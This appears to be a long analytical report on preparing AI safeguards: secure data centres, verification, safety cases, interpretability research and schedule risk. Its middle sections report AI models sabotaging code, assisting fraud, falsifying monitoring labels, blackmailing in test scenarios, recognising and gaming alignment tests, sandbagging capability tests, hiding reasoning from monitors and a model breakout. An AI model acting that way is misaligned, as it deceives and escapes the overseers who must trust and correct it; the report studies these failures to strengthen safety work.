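Suppose the feasibility study takes 6 months, the prototype takes 12 months to build and 6 to test, and the full-scale site takes 24 months to build and 6 to test. Only the building times have data behind them. In strict sequence, the total is

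6 + 12 + 6 + 24 + 6 = 54 months.

A programme that began in January 2027 would finish in July 2031. To finish in three years, the government would have to start the full-scale site as soon as the feasibility study ended, which gives 6 + 24 + 6 = 36 months and a finish in January 2030. But the prototype's test results would arrive in month 24, with only six months of work left on the full-scale site. If the tests revealed a flaw in the shielding or layout, correcting it could use up the time the overlap saved. Nevo's two-to-three-year schedule is therefore possible for a full-scale site only if steps overlap or some go unusually fast.

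Even January 2030 may be too late. It falls about a year after the date by which Kokotajlo gives even odds of automated AI R&D, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after that automation.

### Running a model is easier to secure than training one

Secure facilities that only run trained models could be ready sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for such facilities at SL5 and concludes that developers can build them today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, some joined by "data diodes", which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components behave as specified.

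In May 2025, Thiergart listed it as an open question whether companies could run models at SL5 at all. RAND concludes that they can, for users who can accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) similarly recommends a special-purpose AI data centre with no networking and very few people on site, for users who can tolerate delays and interruptions. Comer and Young see only limited potential in adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre.

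Fixed software is practical for inference because a finished model runs much the same computation for every query. Engineers can remove every feature the software doesn't need and test what remains. The weights enter once and never have to leave, and the queries and answers that cross the boundary are tiny by comparison. Fixed software is less practical for training because researchers keep changing the code, the weights change at every step, and the model takes in huge amounts of outside data. When a training run goes wrong, somebody has to investigate, so more people need access to the system.

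RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The facilities would protect a model only after it arrived. If a company trained the model at an ordinary site, a spy could copy it there before the move, and the ideas behind it would still be in the company's documents and known to its employees.

Automated AI R&D fits this design badly. An AI researcher must test new code and train experimental models, which it can't do in a facility with fixed software. A company could run the AI researcher inside the facility and its experiments elsewhere, but the researcher would then wait on a slow connection for every result, and the experimental site would also need strong security. The inference facility is therefore a good substitute when a company wants to use a dangerous model safely, but not when it wants to develop the model's successor.

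"Today" also refers to the technology, not to a building that is ready to open, and RAND still calls for detailed design and prototypes. By the figures above, a government that skipped the feasibility study and began building an inference site in January 2027 would finish testing it in mid-2028, three years before the full-scale site in the strict sequence.

### Security and verification in the same building

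Good security makes some kinds of verification possible. Inspectors can monitor a model's use only at sites they know about, so one stolen copy of the weights could defeat the arrangement. Keeping the weights in a few places may be the only way to monitor their use. An isolated site also has fewer outside connections to watch. The owner wants to block hidden radio signals so that spies can't receive secrets, and the inspector wants them blocked so that the owner can't smuggle out the results of forbidden work.

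Cankaya's verification design and SL5 are likely to conflict over who and what may enter the data centre. In Cankaya's design, inspectors continuously monitor who goes in and which devices they touch, and the rival country installs its own sensors and network taps. SL5 allows escorted visitors, but its supply-chain rules exist largely to keep hostile hardware out. Cankaya would let the owner observe everything the rival's devices send, with the aim of leaving the site no less secure than before. A security officer would want to see that design survive serious attacks before letting the devices in.

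Putting a data centre on a military base would supply guards and fences quickly, but foreign inspectors would have to pass through a place full of unrelated secrets, which would give the government a strong reason to refuse them entry. Nevo proposes that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy lead construction of the full-scale sites, so American officials could have to decide early whether to build on a base. A separate site with its own entrance would keep inspection possible. It costs least to arrange before anyone buys the land, perhaps years before there is an agreement to verify.

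Encryption causes a more technical conflict, because a network tap can fingerprint only the scrambled version of encrypted data. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that participants in a workshop of about 40 people identified possible conflicts with SL5 on this point and discussed workarounds. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the data centre's owner keep the temporary encryption keys, so that a secure facility can later unscramble any records inspectors choose to check. Baker and colleagues add that taps needn't weaken encryption overall and might even help strengthen it.

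Keeping the keys should work for traffic that the owner's equipment encrypts at the edge of the site, but it looks harder for traffic between AI chips. The SL5 standard calls for the chips to encrypt that traffic themselves and to hold the keys where the host computer can't read them, so the owner may have no keys to hand over. A chip maker could add a way to release old keys under strict conditions, but it would have to do so before tapeout. If security engineers settle their chip requirements without consulting verification engineers, inspectors could be unable to check the next generation of secure chips from inside the site.

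### What security costs, and why companies wait

SL5 would slow research in many small ways. Inside a weight enclave, nobody may write and run code interactively, which is how researchers often explore a puzzling result. Interpretability researchers would be affected most, because they need direct access to the weights and would have to get each new piece of code tested and signed. Protecting ideas is even more disruptive. At the highest security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to restrict researchers' travel and communication. Thiergart thinks that dividing information as strictly as American intelligence programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and doubts that leading engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert.

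Thiergart doesn't quantify the slowdown, but a company has reason to fear it. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival moving at the same pace. If security slows its research by 20 per cent, it loses a fifth of a month's lead every month, and the rival catches up after 6 / 0.2 = 30 months. At 50 per cent, the rival catches up in a year. The company therefore has good reason to delay activating SL5 until a state would put its full effort into stealing the models, and the task force's plan allows for this by separating preparation from activation. However, the company can't undo any theft that happens before activation.

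Preparation is easier to afford. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a large data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If SL5 raised the cost of everything else by 50 per cent, the total would rise by $7 billion, or 16 per cent. Secure chips could add more.

Companies may still spend too little on security, because others would bear much of the harm from a breach. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war, which wouldn't affect the company's profits in peacetime. A company that pays for strong security also falls behind competitors that don't. A common requirement would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covered, but not against rivals abroad. Thiergart instead suggests rewards for companies that reach SL4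 or SL5, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations.

IAPS finds that security is simpler and cheaper to include at the outset, and that some features cannot be added later. AI companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres, and many of the buildings they are now constructing without these features may never be suitable for SL5.

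## Interpretability and other evidence before an alignment safety case

Good security keeps other people from stealing a powerful model, but it doesn't show that the model is safe for its owner to use. A company could keep the weights in a shielded building and still hand its research to a model that sabotages the work. Before relying on a model for its research, the company needs a safety case, and interpretability research is one possible source of evidence for it.

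### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers wrote safety cases long before AI companies did. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A safety case starts with a claim about one system in one use, such as "this model will not secretly sabotage our research". Developers divide that claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, and keep dividing until evidence can support each one. The evidence may be test results, records of past use or measurements of the model's internal activity. Someone who doubts the conclusion can then identify which smaller claim they doubt.

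Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a safety case for its own models. Its section on misalignment argues from eight claims. One is that undetected, severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: Anthropic's record with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the particular training these models received, and an alignment assessment of the models themselves.

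None of the four lines of evidence alone supports a verdict stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic reaches its stronger verdict by combining them, which is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could undermine both the test results and Anthropic's record with earlier models, which also rests partly on tests. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

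### Which arguments outlast better models

*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments available to a developer into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument relies on containing a model that might otherwise cause one. Both arguments weaken as models become more capable. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would behave well even though it could do great harm. A deference argument relies on credible AI advisers that vouch for the model.

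An inability argument needs evidence about the model's skills and hardly any about its goals, because a model that can't write working malware won't do so whatever its goals are. The exception is a model that deliberately does badly on tests of its skills, which is why Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Developers can also misjudge a model's skills after "unlearning", which trains it to forget hazardous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied on such a method might conclude that a model was incapable when someone could still recover the knowledge.

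Inability arguments also stop working once models become capable enough. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that future systems will pass the capability thresholds on which these arguments depend, after which developers will have to argue that their models are trustworthy. The July 2026 breakout by unreleased OpenAI models would have invalidated any safety case that relied on their inability to escape. Developers therefore need a trustworthiness case by the day their last adequate inability argument fails. They may not know that date until they test the model that passes the threshold, when they have only weeks to prepare the case.

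A company that defers to an AI adviser still needs evidence about the adviser's goals. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the company's risk assessment, written by its own model, Claude. Such a review can catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it is weak evidence of safety until somebody has shown by other means that Claude is trustworthy.

### The chain for a trustworthiness case

Nobody can read a model's aims directly from its weights, so a trustworthiness case starts with research.

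| Step | What must come first | Repeat for each new generation of models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a method that gives evidence about a model's aims | Nothing | Only if the old method stops working |
| 2. Show that it detects planted problems | A method from step 1 | Yes, with problems planted in the new model |
| 3. Show that it works on newer and larger models | Step 2, and the new model itself | Yes |
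| 4. Set a standard of proof | Nothing, though step 2 shows what is achievable | Only if the stakes rise |
| 5. Have outsiders review the case | Steps 2 to 4, for a verdict | Yes |

Different teams can work on different methods at the same time, while a regulator or company sets the standard of proof. Steps 2 and 3 have to come after the method, and part of each has to wait until the new model exists. That part falls in the pause before a company hands over its research, when time is shortest.

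Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an early version of step 2 in the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. One team planted a flaw in a model, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. In newer work, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of an altered model with the same neuron in the original, which helps an auditor find planted behaviours. Because testers know what was planted, they can measure how often a method finds it. But problems that arise on their own in training may look different from the ones researchers think to plant, and an auditor may have no clean version of the model for comparison.

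The standard of proof determines how much of this testing a company must do. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden harmful aim. Its method detects such an aim with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the remaining chance of a harmful aim is

0.1(1 − *d*) / (0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9).

A method that detects half of harmful aims lowers the chance from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. At 90 per cent detection it falls to about 1.1 per cent, and at 99 per cent detection to about 0.1 per cent.

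The company also has to show that the method is that good. If the method finds all of 29 independently planted problems, the company can be 95 per cent confident that it detects more than 90 per cent of such problems, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. Showing a detection rate above 99 per cent with the same confidence requires at least 299 planted problems and no misses. The exercise in Amodei's essay involved one planted flaw. Even 299 successes would be evidence only about the kinds of problem planted and the model used. A standard of proof that sounds modest can therefore require hundreds of altered models for each generation, and a company that sets the standard late may have built too few.

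Outside review must also be repeated for each new generation of models. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took 11 weeks. If a company produced a new model every 13 weeks and each needed a review of that length, two weeks would be left for everything that must happen before the review. Giving outsiders early access takes some of this work off the critical path. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team has begun to receive access similar to an employee's, after a year in which METR reviewed several of the company's risk reports. Reviewers who already know the systems can start on a new safety case sooner, but they still can't finish before the company has measured the new model.

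### Amodei's 2027 target

Amodei's essay also set a date for step 1. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet that within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035 counting from April 2025, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. The essay compares this use of interpretability to an MRI scan.

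The longer estimate has drawn attention because it falls after many forecasts of powerful AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* contrasts it with predictions of human-level systems as early as 2027. Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI R&D will be automated by the end of 2028, at least 16 months before the MRI would arrive. Amodei suggests that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend some of it on interpretability. Even a two-year lead would cover the gap only if the research finished near the early end of the range.

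At the time, the main approach was to separate a model's internal activity into recognisable parts. Researchers had hoped that each neuron, a small unit that outputs a single number, would stand for one concept, but most seemed to respond to several unrelated ones. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network holds more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons that matched single concepts. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these "features" in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic would have found at most 3 per cent of them.

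#### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for a complete account of this kind in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and made slower progress than it could have. The team had measured success by how accurately, and with how few features, an autoencoder reproduced a model's activity, but nobody could say how good that score had to be for the tool to be useful. When the team tried the features on practical tasks, the results were often poor. For example, it had predicted that a detector built from features would work better on unfamiliar data, but the detector mostly didn't.

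The team now ties each project to a "proxy task", an objective test on which success would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues don't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with enough time and investment. But Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda's earlier reply to Amodei's essay, argues against counting on interpretability for highly reliable safeguards, which Nanda had once supported.

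One reader of the team's announcement objected that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that researchers who consider only work likely to pay off within ten years will miss them. Working back from a deadline creates the same pressure, because the planner will drop any research that isn't expected to finish in time, including some that might have finished early. That is a reason to keep some people on the ambitious version, but a plan can't depend on their success.

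#### The return to neurons

In late 2026 several groups reported that the original problem may have been smaller than it seemed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits count each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 90 per cent of these outputs had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

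The two figures come from different models and different measures, so they don't show a fiftyfold improvement. Cammarata attributes the older result mainly to weak tools and misread evidence. Many jobs that looked unrelated had developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata also warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how strongly a neuron must respond for the response to count.

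In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more quantitatively on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity they studied each time the model ran. Its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent, so an investigator can ignore most of that activity at any moment. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. From a description alone, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, when the comparison was random text.

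Two groups not involved in Goodfire's work reached compatible results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features, which removes one reason to train an autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Anthropic published their work in November, but it came from the company's fellowship programme for outside researchers and doesn't commit the company to the approach.

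The evidence is thinnest for step 3 of the chain, showing that a method works on larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. With the permitted rise in error fixed at 2.9 per cent, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell with size, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number it had to keep rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. An investigator would therefore have more to read with each larger model, even if every neuron were perfectly clear. AI agents could do much of the reading, but investigators would then have to trust the agents. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether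 the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs, though at least some probably do.

#### Where this leaves the target

Detecting a problem also takes more than a readable neuron. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to spot harmful text, and the neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. None of the neuron studies measures what share of a model's real faults the tools would find, which is what Amodei's target was about.

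Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had over the previous year favoured research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had previously focused mainly on fully understanding how models work by breaking them into parts. It now investigates why models misbehaved in recent security incidents and is developing monitors that read a model's internal activity while it works.

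As 2026 ends, Anthropic has not shown that it can reliably detect most problems in its models. It has missed its target if "by 2027" meant before the year began, but has up to a year left if it meant during 2027. The return to neurons makes success more likely than it looked when DeepMind changed course, though planners still shouldn't assume it. Interpretability tools already help answer specific questions about individual models, and a safety case may need only some of those answers.

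### When a model recognises the test

Behavioural tests are the obvious substitute for looking inside a model, and they are good at showing that a model can't be trusted. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI. One such result is enough to defeat a claim that a model is trustworthy, and obtaining it requires no interpretability. Good results support such a claim only for situations that resemble the tests. Amodei compares relying on them to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is obviously unreliable.

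Good results on alignment tests can be misleading. Nanda and colleagues recount that the rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When interpretability researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The true rate may be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

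Running more tests doesn't solve the problem of a model recognising when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8 per cent of situations that it takes to be real. If it never recognises a test, the chance that it passes 100 tests in a row is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured rate of misbehaviour falls to 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 per cent, and the chance of 100 passes rises to 0.996^100, or about 67 per cent. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against an 8 per cent misbehaviour rate if the model never recognises tests, but almost no evidence if it recognises 95 per cent of them. The company can't tell which case applies without estimating how often the model recognises tests.

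Interpretability therefore looks like a hard dependency for a trustworthiness case once models recognise most tests, but it can be quite crude. The researchers who corrected the Sonnet tests subtracted one pattern of activity without having a complete account of the model. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda notes that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones. Most of the time in Amodei's 5-to-10-year estimate is for a far more complete tool, "an MRI for AI". A way to check whether the model is treating something as a test would take much less time to develop. It would still have to work on each new model, and researchers would need planted examples to show that the subtraction removes the model's awareness of being tested.

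Monitoring a model's written reasoning, the main defence in Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan, is becoming a weaker substitute for interpretability. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A company that based its safety case on written reasoning in 2025 would have to recheck that evidence in 2026, and might have to replace it with evidence from monitors that read the model's internal activity.

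### Arguing from how the model was trained

A developer could also use the training method as evidence. If a certain kind of training reliably produces good behaviour in situations very different from the training examples, the model's behaviour in untested situations is easier to predict, and the developer has less need to inspect its internal workings.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested which kinds of training carry over in this way. It used fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 per cent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times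 as much training text.

The researchers then tried examples quite unlike the tests. In each example, a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples matched the best earlier result, which had taken 85 million. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose back to 19 per cent. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment.

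Training on scenarios close to the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on separate audits. This made the tests less useful as evidence and left the model about as unsafe as before. Anthropic trained only two released models on such scenarios, including Sonnet 4.5. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kind of training. Sonnet 4.5's good scores were therefore doubtful, both because it recognised tests and because it had been trained on similar ones. A company that wants to use a test in a safety case has to keep the test, and anything like it, out of the training data.

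Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI partway through its development. The effects tended to disappear after later reasoning training and didn't extend to more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training. Both findings could be right, since the teams used different models and documents, but a safety case can't assume that such effects generally persist. Lindsey also writes that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

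Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current models still misbehave on tasks whose results are hard to check, probably because training rewards them for appearing to succeed. It adds that character training hasn't fixed this. Much alignment research is also hard to check, so a model that resists blackmail could still do that research badly while making it look finished. AI agents can now correct some alignment failures, but Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that the tests used to judge the corrections are only proxies for real misbehaviour.

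Kutasov and colleagues experimented mostly on small and medium-sized models, have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale, and can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action. Their results could form part of a trustworthiness case because they give a reason to expect good behaviour beyond the tests. The company would have to repeat the main experiments when it changed its training methods or built a much larger model. Repeating them may be quicker than interpreting the new model's internals, because the experiments already have a standard design.

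### Honesty through debate

Debate, a proposed training method, would give a different reason to trust a model. Two copies of the model argue for opposing answers and look for flaws in each other's reasoning, and a judge who couldn't settle the question alone picks the winner. If a false argument is easier to expose than to defend, a model trained to win should learn to be honest.

The UK's AI Security Institute sketched a safety case based on debate in 2025, for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. It rests on four claims: the system has become good at debating, good debaters are mostly honest, the system stays honest while in use, and the company can tolerate occasional errors. None of these claims requires reading the system's internal workings, so debate could replace interpretability in principle.

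The first two claims have gaps. A dishonest debater might win with an argument so long that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the mistake. A model might also avoid trying its best strategies during training, so that training never changes them. To rule that out, the company would need evidence about what the model was holding back, the kind of evidence it had hoped to do without. If researchers established that good debaters are honest, that finding might carry over to later models, but the company would still have to show that each new model debates well and stays honest in use.

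## Calculating what fails when the deadline moves forward

If a plan needs verification, a secure facility and a safety case all at once, the work runs in three parallel chains with the same deadline.

Suppose a company wants to hand its research to an AI system, and its government will allow this only under a verified international limit, inside a secure building and with a safety case. The durations here are invented round numbers, and the published lead times for the real steps are much less tidy. Engineers take 18 months to build a prototype verification device, testers spend 6 months trying to defeat it, and technicians install the finished devices over 12 months. The secure building takes 6 months to design and 24 to construct. Researchers need 24 months to develop an interpretability method and 6 more to build a safety case on it. When all three chains are complete, a 3-month joint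 trial tests whether the devices, building and safety case work together.

### Three chains and one deadline

The verification chain takes 18 + 6 + 12 = 36 months. The facility takes 6 + 24 = 30, and the safety case takes 24 + 6 = 30. The trial can't start until month 36, so the plan finishes at month 39.

With a 48-month deadline, the trial must begin by month 45. Verification then has 45 − 36 = 9 months of float, and the other two chains have 15 each. If the deadline moves forward to month 24, the trial must begin by month 21. Verification then has 21 − 36 = −15 months of float, and the other two chains have −9 each, so every chain is late.

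| Step | Months | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start (deadline 48) | Float (deadline 48) | Latest start (deadline 24) | Float (deadline 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification prototype | 18 | 0 | 18 | 9 | 9 | −15 | −15 |
| Hostile testing | 6 | 18 | 24 | 27 | 9 | 3 | −15 |
| Installation | 12 | 24 | 36 | 33 | 9 | 9 | −15 |
| Facility design | 6 | 0 | 6 | 15 | 15 | −9 | −9 |
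| Construction | 24 | 6 | 30 | 21 | 15 | −3 | −9 |
| Interpretability method | 24 | 0 | 24 | 15 | 15 | −9 | −9 |
| Safety case | 6 | 24 | 30 | 39 | 15 | 15 | −9 |
| Joint trial | 3 | 36 | 39 | 45 | 9 | 21 | −15 |

The US Government Accountability Office's *Definitions of Total Float and Free Float* treats any activity with zero or negative float as critical. By that definition, none of the eight steps is critical at 48 months and all of them are at 24. Activities along a path share their float, so the three verification steps need to save 15 months in total, rather than 15 months each. Saving that time anywhere between the start of the prototype and the end of the trial would bring the chain back on schedule.

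For a deadline of *D* months, verification has *D* − 39 months of float and the other two chains have *D* − 33. Moving the deadline from 48 months to 39 uses up the plan's float but doesn't make anything late. At 38 months the plan fails because of verification alone, while the other two chains still have five months of float. Below 33 months all three chains are late, and speeding up only one of them isn't enough to meet the deadline.

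By month 24, the testers have finished with the prototype, but technicians haven't installed any devices. The builders have done 18 of their 24 months of work. The researchers have a working method but no safety case. The teams have completed 72 of the plan's 99 months of work, or 73 per cent, but haven't finished any of the chains. If an unfinished chain provides no benefit, halving the time eliminates the plan's whole benefit.

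### When a faster chain stops helping

Verification is the slowest chain, so it is the natural one to speed up. If engineers build the prototype in 12 months instead of 18, verification finishes at month 30 and the plan at month 33, and all three chains are equally long. Taking another six months off the prototype would not shorten the plan, because the trial still could not start until the building and the safety case were finished. To finish one month sooner, the planner now has to take a month off each of the three chains, or a month off the trial.

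Scheduling theory treats shortening a project as a search for the cheapest "cut", a set of activities that includes at least one from every critical path. *Min Cost Flow on Unit Capacity Networks and Convex Cost K-Flow* (Hochbaum, 2016) describes a method by Phillips and Dessouky that repeatedly finds the cheapest cut and shortens the project by one unit of time.

Suppose that saving a month costs $10 million on verification, $40 million on the facility, $20 million on the safety case and $50 million on the trial, which can't take less than two months. Bringing the plan from 39 months to 24 means saving 15. The first six come from verification and cost $60 million. The seventh comes from the trial, for $50 million. The last eight have to come from the verification, facility and safety case chains at once, at 10 + 40 + 20 = $70 million a month, or $560 million. The total is $670 million, and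 more than four fifths of it pays for the last eight months.

Costs rise this way in any network where each activity has a fixed price per month saved. Hochbaum shows that each further month saved then costs at least as much as the one before. Activities also have minimum durations. If design takes 6 months, construction at least 20 and the trial 2, the plan can't finish before month 28, even with unlimited money for everything else.

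### Merge bias

So far, every step has taken exactly as long as planned. Now suppose that each chain has a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time, and that the chains run late for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three are on time is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or 34 per cent. The plan will probably be late, although each team can truthfully report that it will probably be on time. Schedulers call this merge bias, because it arises where several paths merge into one step. To give the whole plan a 70 per cent chance, each chain would need a chance of about 89 per cent.

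GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes the construction schedule for a US Coast Guard cutter. In early 2011 the schedule had 3,920 activities left, and the programme's last review had identified only one risk. The milestone that worried officials most was already five days late and had 57 activities leading into it. Even if each of those 57 had an independent 99 per cent chance of being on time, the milestone would have had only a 56 per cent chance.

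PERT, the Navy's method of estimating durations, misses this effect because it adds the expected durations along the longest path and ignores the other paths. Hulett (2000), in *Project schedule risk analysis*, simulated a small project with three identical paths. PERT predicted that it would finish on 21 September. Each path had about a 45 per cent chance of meeting that date, so the chance that all three would meet it was about 9 per cent. On average, the simulated project finished on 24 September.

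MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, examined the size and direction of the errors that PERT's assumptions introduce. For one real project, *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* found an error large enough to convince a manager that the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. The bias is large when parallel paths have similar expected lengths and very uncertain durations.

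Speeding up the slowest chain creates the first of those conditions. Suppose each chain's finish date follows a bell curve around its planned date, with a standard deviation of six months. In the original plan, the last chain to finish does so at month 38 on average, so the whole plan finishes at month 41 on average, instead of month 39 as in the simple schedule. After engineers take six months off the prototype, these averages fall to about month 35 for the last chain and month 38 for the plan, which is five months later than in the simple schedule. The six-month saving brings the expected finish forward by only three months because the facility or the safety case now often finishes last.

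A single cause can also make several chains run late. GAO calls durations correlated when one outside influence moves them in the same direction. In its example of building a house, strong correlation between related trades barely moved the median finish, from 25 to 24 February, but pushed the date by which the house had an 80 per cent chance of being finished from 4 to 9 March. In GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers*, the planner lists each cause once and assigns it to every activity it would affect. If the cause occurs in a simulated run, all of those activities change together. In an AI plan, the speed of AI progress is one such cause, and it affects every safeguard.

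### Layers that share a deadline

A hypothetical plan has three safeguards, or layers, whose teams have never met and don't use each other's work. The deadline is equally likely to be short or long. Each layer has a 0.2 chance of being ready by a short deadline and a 0.9 chance by a long one, so its overall chance of being ready is (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55.

Someone who knew only the 55 per cent might treat the layers as independent. All three would then fail with probability 0.45³, or 9.1 per cent, and all three would be ready with probability 0.55³, or 16.6 per cent. But all three layers face the same deadline in any one future, so the calculation has to treat the short and long cases separately and then average them:

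P(all three fail) = ½(0.8³ + 0.1³) = 25.7 per cent

P(all three are ready) = ½(0.2³ + 0.9³) = 36.9 per cent.

| Outcome | Short deadline | Long deadline | True overall chance | If the layers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 51.2% | 0.1% | 25.7% | 9.1% |
| At least one is ready | 48.8% | 99.9% | 74.3% | 90.9% |
| All three are ready | 0.8% | 72.9% | 36.9% | 16.6% |

For the general formula, let *T* be the time available and let *p*ᵢ(*t*) be the chance that layer *i* is ready when *T* = *t*. If the layers have nothing else in common,

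P(all *n* are ready) = E[*p*₁(*T*) × *p*₂(*T*) × … × *p*ₙ(*T*)]

P(all *n* fail) = E[(1 − *p*₁(*T*)) × (1 − *p*₂(*T*)) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ(*T*))].

E is the average over all possible deadlines, weighted by their probabilities. The independent calculation averages each layer's chance before multiplying, but the correct method is to multiply the layers' chances for each deadline and then average the results.

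With two equally good layers, the error has a simple size. If *p̄* is the average chance that one layer is ready, then

P(both are ready) = *p̄*² + Var(*p*(*T*))

P(both fail) = (1 − *p̄*)² + Var(*p*(*T*)).

Var is the variance, which measures how much a layer's chance depends on the deadline. Here it is 0.35² = 0.1225, since 0.2 and 0.9 both lie 0.35 from the average. The shared deadline therefore adds 12.25 percentage points to the chance that both layers are ready and the same amount to the chance that both fail.

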